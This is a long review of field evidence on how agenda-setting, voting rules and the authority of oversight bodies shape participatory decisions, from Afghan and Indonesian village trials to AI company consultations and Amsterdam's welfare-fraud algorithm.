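In the United States, federal agencies generally have to invite written comments on a proposed rule and consider them before making it final. Anyone can comment, so attendance is hardly a barrier. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI that 10 agencies had issued. They examined the evidence that different groups cited.

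The researchers analyzed only 2,664 of the comments. They excluded comments under two pages long, which made up about three-quarters of the original total and came mostly from individuals, because earlier work had found that such comments seldom contain much substance. They also removed copies of campaign letters, which rarely have a measurable influence on rules. In one of these letters, people who described themselves as artists or small-business owners objected that AI companies had used their work without consent or payment. Many of the people most directly affected by AI may therefore have commented with little chance of changing anything.

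Businesses submitted 709 of the longer comments, more than any other group. But in comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

Tran and colleagues also found that more than half of the 779 commenters cited their own organization's work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55 percent of these citations. The 38 included companies, charities, universities and trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, it was more often work that had not yet been peer reviewed.

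Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information. This is useful evidence against one theory of how capture works, but citation counts are a poor guide to influence. A company describing its own unreleased system may have nothing to cite, yet a regulator may find its account more useful than a long list of papers. The study also looked only at consultations that led to some government response, and it did not measure whether the comments changed any rules.

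Studies of other kinds of regulation are less reassuring. Tran and colleagues describe research that found businesses had a disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they referred to a public comment. Agencies often discussed comments they rejected, especially those from well-funded groups, partly to protect themselves in court. A written reply is therefore better evidence that an agency read a comment than that the comment had any influence.

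### Pay, training and independent advice

Paying participants would compensate them for their time, and might bring in people who cannot afford to miss work. One of the researchers whom Kim and colleagues interviewed recommended mentioning payment early when contacting community groups, but admitted that an offer of money from a stranger can sound like market research. The review did not compare paid recruitment with unpaid. Even if payment raised attendance, the Kenyan experiment gives little reason to think that higher attendance alone would change the decision.

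Training has a better record when it prepares people for a specific job. In a Kenyan trial that Casey describes, parents on school committees learned how to interview, hire and supervise contract teachers, and gained more influence over how their schools were run. Nepotism in hiring fell and pupils learned more. In Uganda, meetings between residents and clinic staff improved health care and health when facilitators also gave residents information about the clinic's services. A cheaper version that left out this information was less effective.

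In India, however, telling villagers about their schools and giving them tools to test children did not improve learning. The Kenyan parents had real influence over hiring, which may be why their training mattered. These results suggest that an AI panel's members should be taught to read a developer's safety tests and question its staff about them, rather than given a general introduction to AI. They also suggest that the training would achieve little if the panel had no influence over what happened next.

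Independent technical advice might help most with the last step, getting a proper answer. The residents of Laikipia had no engineer of their own to dispute the council's view of what was feasible. Members of an AI panel are in a similar position when a company tells them a safeguard would be impossible or too expensive. An adviser working for the panel could tell them whether that was true and point out when a reply had avoided the question.

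The trials in schools and clinics are only a rough guide to whether any of this would work in AI governance, but an assembly could test it at little cost. Organizers could offer higher pay to a random half of invitees and see whether more low-income people accept. They could also give some randomly chosen small groups an independent adviser, then compare how many of each group's recommendations received a specific answer and how many changed the final decision.

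## Who sets the agenda and how the choice is made

A panel can question only the options put in front of it. Whoever draws up the list can therefore determine the result, even when others make the choice. Suppose 60 villagers want a well and 40 want a road. If the ballot lists one well and one road, the well wins. If it lists the road and two wells at different sites, the well's supporters may split 30 to 30, and the road then wins with 40 votes. If it lists no well, the 60 can vote only for something they did not want.

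Economists have mostly experimented with how the choice is made. In Afghanistan and Indonesia, they replaced meetings with secret ballots but let the same people as before draw up the list of proposed projects.

### Ballots and meetings in Afghanistan

In each of the 250 villages in the Afghan trial, the elected council consulted residents and then wrote a list of projects, which villagers could not change afterward. Half of the villages, chosen at random, then held a referendum by secret ballot. All adults could vote, and the result counted only if at least half of them did. The most popular projects received funding until the money ran out. In the other villages, the council held an open meeting to discuss the list and then chose the projects itself.

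Beath and colleagues report in their 2017 article on the trial that referendums reduced local elites' influence over both the type of project and its location. Two working papers from 2013 give the detailed figures, and they differ in some important ways.

Monitors watched the process in 127 villages. In the January 2013 paper, Beath and colleagues report that meetings drew 143 villagers on average, about a third of the adults. In the average referendum, about 60 percent of adults voted. About half of the council members spoke at the meetings, compared with one in eight of the other men and one in twenty of the other women. In 35 percent of the meetings, council members made the choice by themselves.

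Before the researchers assigned the voting rules, they asked three groups in each village which of 15 projects the village should build with $60,000. The groups were ten randomly chosen male heads of household, six to nine leading men, and six to nine leading women, most of whom were related to powerful men. This table, based on the January paper, shows how often each group's favorite project got through each stage in villages that held meetings. The figures in parentheses show how many percentage points higher or lower the rate was in referendum villages.

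| | Ordinary men's favorite | Leading men's favorite | Leading women's favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the council's list | 64% (+4.8) | 69% (0.0) | 59% (+2.1) |
| Among the projects chosen | 56% (+1.2) | 54% (−4.6) | 46% (−1.8) |
| First in line to be built | 33% (−7.2) | 37% (−14.5) | 25% (−11.3) |

Only the last two figures in the bottom row are too large to attribute to chance. The typical list had five projects and the typical village chose three, so a vote could change little except the order.

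The referendum also did not move ordinary men's favorite project to first place. Electricity projects gained instead, coming first in 38 percent of referendum villages compared with 19 percent of meeting villages. In the October 2013 paper, Beath and colleagues call this result puzzling because they see no good theoretical reason for a referendum to favor one type of project. The effect was clear only in villages where neither the elite nor the ordinary men had put electricity first. Women may be part of the explanation, since they cast about half of the votes but the survey had asked only leading women what they wanted.

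The October paper uses a more revealing test, which estimates whether a village was more likely to choose a type of project when a particular group wanted it, after allowing for what the other groups wanted. Leading men's preferences affected the choice in the meeting villages but had no detectable effect in the referendum villages. Ordinary men's preferences mattered in both. This is good evidence that voting weakened the elite's influence, but it doesn't show whether ordinary men gained much.

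### How far the projects were from the headman's house

The January paper contained no results on location. Beath and colleagues argued then that location mattered less in Afghanistan than in Indonesia, because an Afghan village is usually a single hamlet. Only 19 percent of villagers had told monitors that location was the most important consideration.

By October, surveyors had recorded the coordinates of projects and headmen's houses in 175 villages. In 98 of these, the headman was the same man as when the village chose its projects. There, projects chosen by referendum were about two-thirds farther from his house than projects chosen at meetings. There was no such gap for projects from outside the program, or in villages where a new headman had since taken over. These two comparisons make it more likely that the headmen in office at the time of the choice had been pulling projects toward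 their own homes, although the main result is of borderline statistical significance.

Villagers who had voted were temporarily more satisfied, but only slightly. On four questions about local leaders and their household's fortunes, answers in referendum villages averaged 0.08 standard deviations more favorable. The difference barely shrank when the researchers controlled for the type of project and whose preferences it matched, so most of it probably came from the vote itself.

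In the October paper, Beath and colleagues conclude that the elite's influence amounted to capture. Villagers were less satisfied where the chosen projects matched the elite's wishes and more satisfied where they matched ordinary men's. They acknowledge that this comparison was not randomized. The 2017 article also finds no systematic evidence that choosing projects by referendum made them more beneficial on average, which weakens the argument. If elites had been steering money toward projects that mainly served themselves, reducing their influence should have produced more useful ones. Casey adds that voting did not affect how quickly villages carried out their projects. The trial therefore shows clearly that voting reduced elite control, but the evidence of capture rests mostly on where the projects were located.

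### What never reached the Afghan ballot

Before the council wrote the list of projects, it knew whether the village would choose by meeting or by vote. Projects that leading men wanted were more likely to get onto the list if the village was going to hold a meeting, but their wishes had no clear effect on it if the village was going to vote. Beath and colleagues suggest that leaders who expected a vote were wary of offering villagers a list they would dislike, while leaders who expected a meeting filled the list with projects they wanted because villagers might try to change it.

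If that is right, a secret ballot restrains the people who write the options as well as those who choose among them. But the difference between the two groups of villages could easily be due to chance, and in the January figures the leading men's favorite reached the list equally often in both groups.

The program may have narrowed the list of projects more than any headman did. A school was the most common first choice among ordinary men in about a fifth of the villages, and a health facility was in about a sixth. Councils rarely proposed either, because the program required them to coordinate such projects with government ministries. In both groups of villages, 40 percent of the men monitors interviewed said some important projects had not been considered. Nearly all of them were still satisfied with the process.

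### A ballot in Indonesia

Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, describes the Indonesian trial of voting in 49 villages of the Kecamatan Development Program. Each hamlet in a village nominated one general project and one women's project. Normally, one village meeting then picked a general proposal and a separate meeting of women picked the women's proposal. Most people at these meetings were officials, neighborhood heads and representatives of village groups.

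Olken randomly assigned 17 of the villages to vote instead. Men received a ballot for the general project, and women received ballots for both. Turnout averaged 79 percent of eligible voters. Voting took about ten minutes, compared with three hours for a meeting.

Voting had almost no effect on the type of general project chosen. Roads and bridges made up 59 percent of the choices in voting villages and 61 percent in the others. Residents who could vote were still happier with the choice and more willing to contribute labor or materials. They remained more satisfied when Olken controlled for the project chosen and how well it matched each person's preferences. He also found more lobbying in the voting villages, but no systematic sign that leaders had bought people's approval with gifts.

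The women's projects changed more. Voting moved them into poorer hamlets, but it also brought the types of project closer to what village and hamlet heads wanted. Olken argues that this happened because voting gave poorer hamlets more power over the final choice, while their leaders still dominated the nominations. The project that women in a poor hamlet won for their own area could therefore be a road their hamlet head had wanted.

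The trial also provides some evidence on what happens when people draw up a list expecting a vote. Hamlets in North Sumatra knew how their village would choose before they made their nominations, while those in the other two provinces found out afterward. In North Sumatra, villages that were going to vote listed more roads, fewer water and sanitation projects, and fewer projects overall. Roads were the most popular choice across the study, but 23 percent of women wanted clean water most, compared with 3 percent of men. Anticipating a vote may therefore have made the lists more popular with the majority and less useful to women. This finding is tentative because the trial included only 19 villages in North Sumatra.

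Facilitators, together with villagers elected to run the program, merged similar or complementary ideas before printing the ballots. Even so, about 40 percent of the remaining projects were the same type as another on the list and differed only in location. When a ballot lists wells at different locations, supporters of wells can split their votes, so the seemingly clerical decision to merge two proposals can determine which project wins.

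### Why the two trials differ

Both trials found that voting made people more satisfied, but only the Afghan trial found that it substantially changed the choice of general projects. Sample size alone may explain the difference, because Olken's trial had 17 voting villages and could have missed an effect as large as the Afghan one.

Beath and colleagues also suggest that Indonesian leaders had less power to lose. After Suharto fell in 1998, most villages elected new heads, and by the time of the trial only 22 percent of village heads had held the post under the old government. Indonesian villages also received grants repeatedly, so a hamlet that gave way one year could expect support the next. Afghan villagers could not be sure of a second grant.

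Who wrote the list of options probably mattered too. In Afghanistan, one council wrote the options and, in villages that used meetings, also chose among them. In villages that held a referendum, voters made the choice instead. In Indonesia, the options came from several hamlets, whose representatives took part in the final meeting. Leaders at the center of the village already controlled less of the process there, so a ballot could not reduce their influence as much. Neither trial randomized who wrote the list, so neither tested this explanation directly.

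The trials do agree that a vote can make people much happier with a choice even when it hardly changes what is chosen. That should worry anyone who judges a process by how participants feel about it.

### Telling donors what they expect to hear

When a village draws up its own list of options, the people who speak for it may shape that list to suit the donor. The economists Jean-Philippe Platteau, Vincent Somville and Zaki Wahhaj published a model of this in 2014. In their model, a donor wants to meet the needs of the poor but cannot observe those needs directly. Local elites can, and they know roughly what the donor expects, so they can describe the village's needs in whatever way will win the project they want for themselves.

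An invented example shows how this can mislead a well-meaning donor. Of 100 villages, 70 most need a school and 30 most need a well, and the donor has guessed these proportions correctly. In half of the villages of each kind, the headman requests a school because he wants one for his own children, whatever his neighbors need. The other headmen report their village's need honestly. The donor expected 70 requests for schools but receives 85, including 15 from villages that most need a well. It cannot tell which 15 these are, and it may even conclude that schools are more popular than it thought and offer more of them next year.

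Elites can most easily distort a community's request when what they want matches the donor's assumptions. A headman who wanted a guest house would have a harder time, because the donor would ask why. This distortion also doesn't show up in the usual evidence, since the project matches the request and the request matches the donor's priorities. Preference surveys help only if someone conducts them before the headman tells everyone what the donor is offering.

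This problem could arise in AI consultations in two ways. A charity or research group that wants a company's funding has reason to report that the public wants what the company is already prepared to do. The company's own participation staff have to persuade the colleagues who build its products, and findings that support existing plans are easier to present. Either group can skew the findings without lying, by giving more space to some answers than to others.

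### Binding a community to rules

A funder can respond to the risk of distortion by making the decision itself, which leaves local knowledge unused, or by setting rules for how the community decides. Malgosia Madajewicz, Anna Tompsett and Ahasan Habib compared these approaches in a randomized trial in Bangladesh, where arsenic contaminates many shallow wells. The program offered communities subsidies and technical advice for safer sources of drinking water, and the researchers varied who made the decisions.

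Project staff made the decisions in some communities, while residents decided however they liked in others. In the rest, residents decided under rules intended to stop a few powerful people from dominating. Women and poor residents had to be adequately represented at the meeting, and everyone there had to agree. Access to safe water improved most under these rules.

The result suggests that how a community decides can matter as much as whether it decides, but it does not show which rule helped. Attendance rules bring more people to the meeting, but they may still be ignored, as the Kenyan meetings showed. Requiring unanimous consent gives each of them a veto, so a landowner who wants the well beside his house has to persuade the neighbors who would walk farthest. But the landowner has a veto too, and people who depend on him for work may not dare to use theirs, so a secret ballot protects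 them better.

Nearly everyone in the community needed safe water, and people disagreed mainly about where it should go. Many AI questions lack that much agreement, so a unanimity rule on a panel with both developers and their critics might prevent any decision, which would favor whoever benefits from leaving things as they are.

### What AI companies have let the public decide

In May 2023 OpenAI invited proposals for a democratic process to "decide what rules AI systems should follow." Under that wording, the public would have a say over how a system behaves, but not over whether the company should build or release it. The ten teams it funded had considerable freedom to design their own methods, but OpenAI described the results as experiments that would not bind the company.

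For *Going public*, Groves (2023) interviewed nine people who worked on public participation at commercial AI labs and three outside experts. The labs used participatory methods only occasionally and without common standards. Staff described scarce resources, conflicting incentives, isolation from product teams and commercial limits on what they could share. They also found it hard to consult people about a general-purpose model, because it has no single use to ask about. This may help explain why companies ask the public about broad values more often than about specific decisions.

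Anthropic gave the public more control over the options later in 2023. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, it asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot, a list of principles used in training. Participants could vote on one another's proposals and add their own, and they contributed more than 1,100 statements.

The organizers supplied the first statements, removed some of those that came in, combined similar ones and turned the rest into principles that a model could be trained on. Facilitators in Indonesia did the same kind of editing, on a smaller scale, before printing ballots. Anthropic trained an experimental model on these principles. When it released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to their constitution.

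OpenAI's 2025 survey on its Model Spec was more closely tied to a real product, since the company changed the document in response. But participants had less power over the agenda because they were responding to material OpenAI had prepared.

| | Who set the topic | Who wrote the options | Who made the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghan meetings | Government program | Village council | Village council |
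| Afghan referendums | Government program | Village council | Voters |
| Indonesian ballots | Government program | Hamlets | Voters, subject to funding |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic and its partner | Mostly participants, with editing | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |

OpenAI's control of all three steps in 2025 does not prove that the company acted against the public's interests. But a binding vote may restrain the people who write the list of options. An Afghan council that offered only unpopular projects, for example, risked an embarrassing result. OpenAI's survey placed no such restraint on the company, which could leave the document unchanged if it disliked the results.

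Every major AI lab now carries out some form of public consultation, according to *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an undated essay on the OECD's AI policy site. Landemore's plan for a global constitution would begin with a more open question, though the companies' own systems would still write the first draft.

### Eighty participatory AI projects

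The same pattern appears well beyond the largest companies. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado et al., 2023) reviewed 80 projects that involved outsiders in designing AI systems. All 80 let participants influence the user interface, for example how a system explains its results. Only eight let them influence the model itself, such as the information it uses, its goal or the cutoffs between its decisions. Three projects involved participants from beginning to end.

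*Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) also cites the same review, in which only ten of the projects involved participants in setting the scope and purpose of the AI.

Consulting people about an interface can be sensible, because a nurse may know better than any engineer which on-screen warning she will notice on a night shift. But some decisions that look technical are choices about who is harmed by mistakes. If a welfare agency uses a model to flag possible fraud, a lower threshold will catch more cheats but also accuse more honest claimants. Claimants can judge that trade-off without knowing how the model works, and they have more at stake in it than in the design of the interface.

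None of the 80 AI projects in the review allowed participants to rule out AI. This is partly due to how the cases were selected, since a community that turned AI down at the first meeting would probably never have appeared in a sample of AI projects. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* mentions exceptional cases in which communities did decide whether to use AI. The review is better evidence about what happens once a project is under way, when the people running it usually decide whom to involve and what to ask them.

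*Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* takes a harsher view, arguing that companies benefit from the appearance of participation because it helps them spread AI more widely. The review cannot establish motives, and cost and convenience could also explain its figures. To find out what people preferred or valued, 68 of the 80 projects used surveys, interviews or similar methods, which are inexpensive.

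Still, the Indonesian trial shows why a company could benefit from the appearance of participation. Villagers thought more highly of a decision after voting on it, even though the vote had barely changed the type of project. *The Right to AI* (2025) examines nine participatory projects and finds that many prioritized sharing knowledge over sharing power. Participants reported trusting algorithmic decisions more and understanding them better. Greater trust is therefore poor evidence that participants influenced anything, and an organizer who wanted approval more than advice could get it by holding a vote on options it had already accepted.

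An AI system also keeps changing after people have given their views on it, whereas a village road is eventually finished. The developer retrains the model, adds data and finds new uses, and each change raises questions that were not on the original list. According to the OECD essay, control usually returns at this point to whoever built or commissioned the system. The essay's author is working with partners in Malawi on a voice-based crisis-reporting system in which community councils are meant to oversee data use, model updates and deployment decisions. The project is at an early stage. Meetings, travel and translation already cost more than a typical AI development budget allows, and a council may be too slow in an emergency.

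No trial has yet compared different ways of writing the options for an AI panel, though an assembly could easily run one. Organizers could give half of the assembly's small groups a finished list of proposals and let the other half strike out items and add their own, including a proposal not to use the system at all. If the second half regularly recommended things that the official list had left out, this would show that the first half's recommendations depended heavily on what the organizers chose to list.

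## What authority the body has beside existing powers

A new body rarely replaces the people who ran things before it. Afghanistan's program put elected councils in charge of its grants but left the headmen and elders in place, and it did not settle whether the councils or these existing leaders would handle other village business. Similarly, when a town sets up an AI panel, the department that wants an AI system, the officials above that department and the elected politicians all keep their powers.

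### Handing out wheat in Afghanistan

In *Do Elected Councils Improve Governance?*, Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2013) tested what happens when old and new leaders can claim the same task. In 2011, about three and a half years after the council elections, they arranged a delivery of free wheat to the 500 villages in the Afghan trial. Villages were due an average of about 1,100 kilograms, enough to feed a sixth of their households for half a month. Village leaders had to decide who needed it most.

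The researchers randomly varied whom the delivery agent put in charge. In half of the 250 villages with elected councils, the agent gave the job to the council. In the other half, the agent invited whomever villagers regarded as their leaders, usually a mix of council members, the headman and elders. In the villages without councils, the agent invited either the customary leaders alone or those leaders together with prominent women.

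Contractors delivered the wheat three days later and collected the leaders' list of recipients. Ten days after that, surveyors arrived unannounced. They interviewed a random sample of households and people on the list, asking who had received wheat and how much.

The first column of figures shows the results where customary leaders worked alone. The other columns show how far each group's results differed from these, in percentage points or kilograms.

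| | Customary leaders alone | Council in charge | Council exists, but not put in charge | Customary leaders with women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed recipients in a vulnerable household | 11.5% | +4.8 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Villagers who said leaders kept some wheat | 8.7% | −1.1 | +3.8 | +5.3 |
| Gap between wheat listed and wheat received | 1.9 kg | +1.8 | +3.2 | +2.0 |
| Villagers who said ordinary people chose or had a say | 27.2% | +0.9 | −9.9 | −8.8 |

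A vulnerable household was one headed by a widow or a sick or disabled man, or one with no man of working age. Across all objective measures of need, councils in charge of the wheat improved targeting by 0.08 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much households or villages ordinarily differ.) Embezzlement did not change. Where a council existed but had no mandate for the wheat, embezzlement was worse by 0.10 standard deviations and fewer villagers had a say. Joint management by customary leaders and women also made embezzlement worse by 0.10 standard deviations.

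These effects are small, and both increases in embezzlement are only borderline significant. Villagers' opinions of whether the wheat had reached the needy did not differ reliably between the groups. A later version of *Do Elected Councils Improve Governance?* concludes that councils improved targeting only when they had the mandate. The 2013 figures are less clear-cut, since a gap in targeting as large as the one between the two kinds of council village would arise by chance about one time in five. The evidence on embezzlement is somewhat stronger, partly because the surveyors could compare the leaders' own list with what people had received, rather than relying only on villagers' opinions.

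### Why a second authority can make theft worse

Surveyors heard that council members and customary leaders each felt entitled to keep some wheat as a fee for managing the distribution, so villagers lost wheat to two fees. Many villagers disliked this because it took food from the poor, but they were reluctant to object publicly to powerful people.

Beath and colleagues explain the result with an older theory of corruption, in which officials who can each take from the same pot take more in total than a single official would. They also cite a theory of why dividing power can still help, which is that two bodies restrain each other if both must agree to the same decision. This restraint is missing when each body can take from the pot without the other's consent.

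The number of people involved cannot fully explain the missing wheat. About 13 percent more people took part in choosing recipients when the council was in charge than when customary leaders worked alone, yet no more wheat went missing. It seems to matter more whether separate groups each think they are owed a share.

The result for women also needs care, because women leaders in villages without councils were usually related to the male leaders by blood or marriage. Inviting them probably gave additional elite households a claim on the wheat. An average of about five women also attended the meetings where the council was in charge, and embezzlement did not rise there. The trial is therefore evidence against adding people to a task without settling their roles, but not against including women.

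Surveys about local government fit this explanation. In 2009, when the councils were managing their grants, the program had no overall effect on how villagers rated their leaders. By 2011, when most of the projects were finished and the councils' role was vaguer, men in program villages were about 7 percentage points less likely than men in other villages to be satisfied with their leaders. Villagers may simply have become more willing to complain, but that would not explain the missing wheat.

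### What the programs achieve on average

The wheat trial looked at one task. Casey combined four randomized trials of CDD to estimate what the programs achieve overall, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This table shows the effects in standard deviations:

| | Local public goods | Economic welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 0.123 | 0.015 |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | 0.013 | −0.090 |
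| Liberia | −0.027 | 0.089 |
| Sierra Leone | 0.204 | 0.376 |
| Weighted average | 0.120 | 0.055 |

If villages follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.120 would move a village from the middle of the ranking past about 5 of every 100 others, and an effect of 0.055 would move it past about 2. These gains are modest, but the programs cost only around $5 per person a year and often operated during or just after a war.

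Effects varied widely between programs. Without Sierra Leone, the average effect on economic welfare would fall to about 0.024, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Villages in Sierra Leone spent more than half of their grants on farming, livestock, job skills and small businesses, while Afghan villages spent almost nothing on these. Afghan projects improved access to clean water and electricity, but the irrigation and road projects, which received the most money, had no measurable benefit for irrigation or transport.

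Communities can generally be trusted to build useful things with small grants, but nobody has yet tested whether local governments would build more with the same money.

### Five tests of whether villages changed

Besides providing facilities such as wells, donors hoped that villagers who ran a project under fair rules would get used to those rules and apply them elsewhere. Asking people whether this has happened encourages them to give the approved answer, so researchers in five countries gave villages something real to decide or share and observed what they did. Most of these tests took place after the program had finished.

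| Country | What researchers observed | Effect of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | How villagers chose between two gifts | None found |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | How villages managed $1,000 | None found |
| Afghanistan | How leaders distributed wheat | Better on one measure with a mandate, worse on two without |
| Liberia | How much 24 residents gave toward a local project | 7.5% more |
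| Sudan | Giving, trust and cooperation in games among 24 residents | None found |

In Liberia, the gain came entirely from groups of both men and women. All-women groups in the program gave no more than similar groups outside it. The researchers suggest that the program helped people deal with an unfamiliar situation, whereas women already had their own associations and ways of organizing.

The Sierra Leone result is more convincing than a typical finding of no effect because the researchers had committed to their tests in advance. Casey and colleagues show that without such a plan, they could have picked outcomes afterward to report that the program had either strengthened or damaged local institutions.

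### Why new procedures stay inside the project

Casey uses the term "project bubble" for cases where villagers follow a program's rules only in the program's own business. Once the funding ends, people will keep the rules only if they have come to prefer them and can persuade those who did well under the old ones. A chief gives up little by letting women sign for the grant, but he would give up much more by letting them help decide who farms which land.

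The programs may also have been treating a problem that villages did not have. Donors often assumed that villagers needed more trust in one another before they could work together, but 95 percent of people surveyed in Sierra Leone, 93 percent in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 85 percent in Afghanistan already said they would trust a neighbor to handle a financial transaction for them. Villages did have a problem with unequal power, with chiefs holding more and women less, but months of meetings did little to change it.

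Many villages also lacked connections to outsiders with money and authority. In the Congolese study, only 5 percent had lobbied the government or a charity for help. Researchers in Sierra Leone offered villages vouchers for a third off building materials if they raised the rest of the money. About half used the vouchers, and villages that had been through the program were no more likely to use them than other villages.

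### Sierra Leone and Congo years later

New habits might take longer to spread than most trials last. *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2023) revisited the Sierra Leone villages 11 years after the program began and found large, lasting gains in public goods and market activity, and modest positive effects on institutions. According to Casey's earlier account of the same data, program villages were nearly three times as likely as the others to have a working grain store. The economic effect had shrunk by about a third but was still large.

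The modest gain in institutions is better than the earlier finding of none, but it is small given the program's heavy spending on facilitation. The researchers had asked experts to predict the results, and policymakers in Sierra Leone were too optimistic.

The results in Congo were worse than those in Sierra Leone. Mvukiyehe and van der Windt went back in 2015, eight years after the program started in 1,250 villages. The buildings had lasted, but *Assessing the Longer Term Impact of Community-Driven Development Programs* found no evidence of an effect on governance, social cohesion, women's empowerment or economic welfare. The Congolese program began with much smaller grants and far less facilitation than Sierra Leone's, which could explain the difference, as could the continuing violence in eastern Congo.

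### Rural assemblies and seats in Congress in Colombia

Newer evidence from Colombia, where reforms connected villages to national power, is more favorable. After the 2016 peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas, the government held assemblies in 170 municipalities where rural residents proposed public investments. It also added 16 seats to the lower house of Congress for victims of the conflict. Political parties could not nominate candidates for these seats, and only people registered at rural polling places could vote in these races. Voters first filled the seats in March 2022.

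*The Rural Margin of Territorial Peace* (Galindo-Silva, 2026) used surveys of 12,466 people, conducted from 2005 to 2023 in 66 municipalities, 22 of which had both reforms. Galindo-Silva measured how engaged people were in solving shared problems, civic life and political parties, then tested whether the gap between rural residents and people in the main town of the same municipality had changed differently in places with the reforms. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed town and countryside equally, such as a new mayor.

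Between 2017 and 2023, rural engagement rose relative to the towns by 0.58 standard deviations more than it did elsewhere. The clearest gains were in working together on shared problems. The result is similar when the comparison starts from 2011, which matters because the 2017 survey contains a suspicious number of repeated answers.

Nearly half of this gain comes from rural areas falling behind towns in municipalities without the reforms. Among the 33 municipalities with complete data, engagement in those with the reforms rose by 0.40 in rural areas and 0.16 in towns between 2011 and 2023. In the comparison municipalities, it fell by 0.28 in rural areas and 0.09 in towns. The government did not assign the reforms at random, and the end of the fighting may have changed rural life in other ways.

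The Colombian evidence also does not show that new habits outlast a program, because the 2023 survey took place while the new representatives were still in office. The assemblies and the seats covered almost exactly the same places, so nobody can separate their effects. Villagers may have become more active because they had gained a voice in the existing state rather than a committee beside it. But the study measured engagement, not influence, and could not establish whether people had become less dependent on political fixers. Observers of the 2022 election reported that some of the winners had links to established political networks.

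### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to identify welfare applications that deserved investigation. More than half of the city's investigations found nothing wrong, and officials hoped to bother fewer people. The city already had a Participation Council of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and their advocates, which advised it on welfare. The city's account, on openresearch.amsterdam, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by three news organizations, agree on most of what followed:

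- **Fall 2021:** Staff presented the plan to the Participation Council. Two more meetings followed.
- **March 2022:** The council told the city to stop. It argued that the algorithm threatened applicants' rights and was out of proportion, since only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.
- **May 2022:** The city's first test showed that the model wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than others. Staff adjusted the training data, and the bias by nationality disappeared in testing.
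- **Spring and summer 2023:** The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. Members of the elected city council had learned of the pilot only in March.
- **November 2023:** Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. The city council agreed the following April.

The Participation Council changed the algorithm's design. The city used fewer variables than it had planned and dropped age, which the council considered discriminatory. But the council had objected to using the algorithm at all, and the city overruled that objection.

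The two accounts disagree about the pilot. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to do better than the old method, wrongly flagging fewer people, and the bias test was inconclusive. The investigators, who had the city run their tests on its data, found that the model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at choosing them. It was also now biased in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals. Both accounts agree on the decisive point, that the city could not rule out that the system discriminated.

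Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very hard to justify a biased pilot. The council's objection may have added to the pressure on him, but the city had already ignored it for more than a year and a half. The project ended because its results were poor and a politician had the power to act on them.

The department that wanted the system also decided how much the objections counted. This gave it control, but it was not a clear case of capture, because staff wanted to treat applicants more fairly and nobody had to rely on the algorithm alone. According to *Researchworthiness*, the project's entry in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch public list of government algorithms, an employee checked each flagged application before an investigation could begin.

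The Participation Council's recommendation has since gained support. The University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) reports that in May 2026, part of a Dutch state commission on discrimination recommended ending the government's current uses of data-driven profiling.

### Input that agencies record but need not follow

Amsterdam at least wrote the objection down and published it. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026), a study of 22 documents about three American cases, argues that the way agencies record public input usually strips out the most challenging parts. Officials need records they can process, such as attendance figures and lists of concerns. A request for better data security fits on such a list, but a demand to abandon the system often does not.

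In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores families when someone reports suspected child abuse. The county described community engagement as a priority and listed six meetings. The outside participants named in the documents were mostly professionals, such as service providers and a family court judge. The families the algorithm scores did not appear as participants.

In Detroit, the police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input. Residents campaigned against it for years, but the city council voted to extend the contract in 2020. A 2021 ordinance requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology. But the police can go ahead without approval in an emergency, and they decide what counts as one.

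Oakland, California, has the strongest rules of the three. A Privacy Advisory Commission reviews each proposed surveillance technology, and the city council can approve it only after considering the commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena call this "a binding no", but the power to refuse belongs to the elected city council, and the commission only advises. The police must also report every year on their use of the technology. The commission has nine volunteers and no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police had failed to hand over documents it had asked for.

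The three cases were chosen for their differences, so they cannot show how common the problem is, and official documents do not show whether a comment changed an official's mind. The evidence of how Detroit's council treated residents' objections comes from a radio station's report, not the council's minutes. Amsterdam is a partial counterexample, since the city stated plainly in its own account that the Participation Council wanted the project stopped. Better records would have made no difference there, because nothing obliged the city to act on what it had recorded.

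### Advice, replies, suspensions and vetoes

An oversight body could have more authority than Amsterdam's without running the agency. The last column of this table shows how each kind of authority might have worked in Amsterdam in March 2022.

| | What an objection does | Amsterdam, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The agency may ignore it | The city changes some variables and continues |
| Duty to reply | The agency must give its reasons, then may continue | The city has to defend the project publicly a year before the pilot |
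| Power to suspend | The agency must stop for a fixed time or until it meets a condition | The project waits for evidence that it is fair and useful |
| Veto | The agency must stop for good | There is no pilot |

No trial appears to have compared these powers in an AI body, so the case for each rests on reasoning and a few examples.

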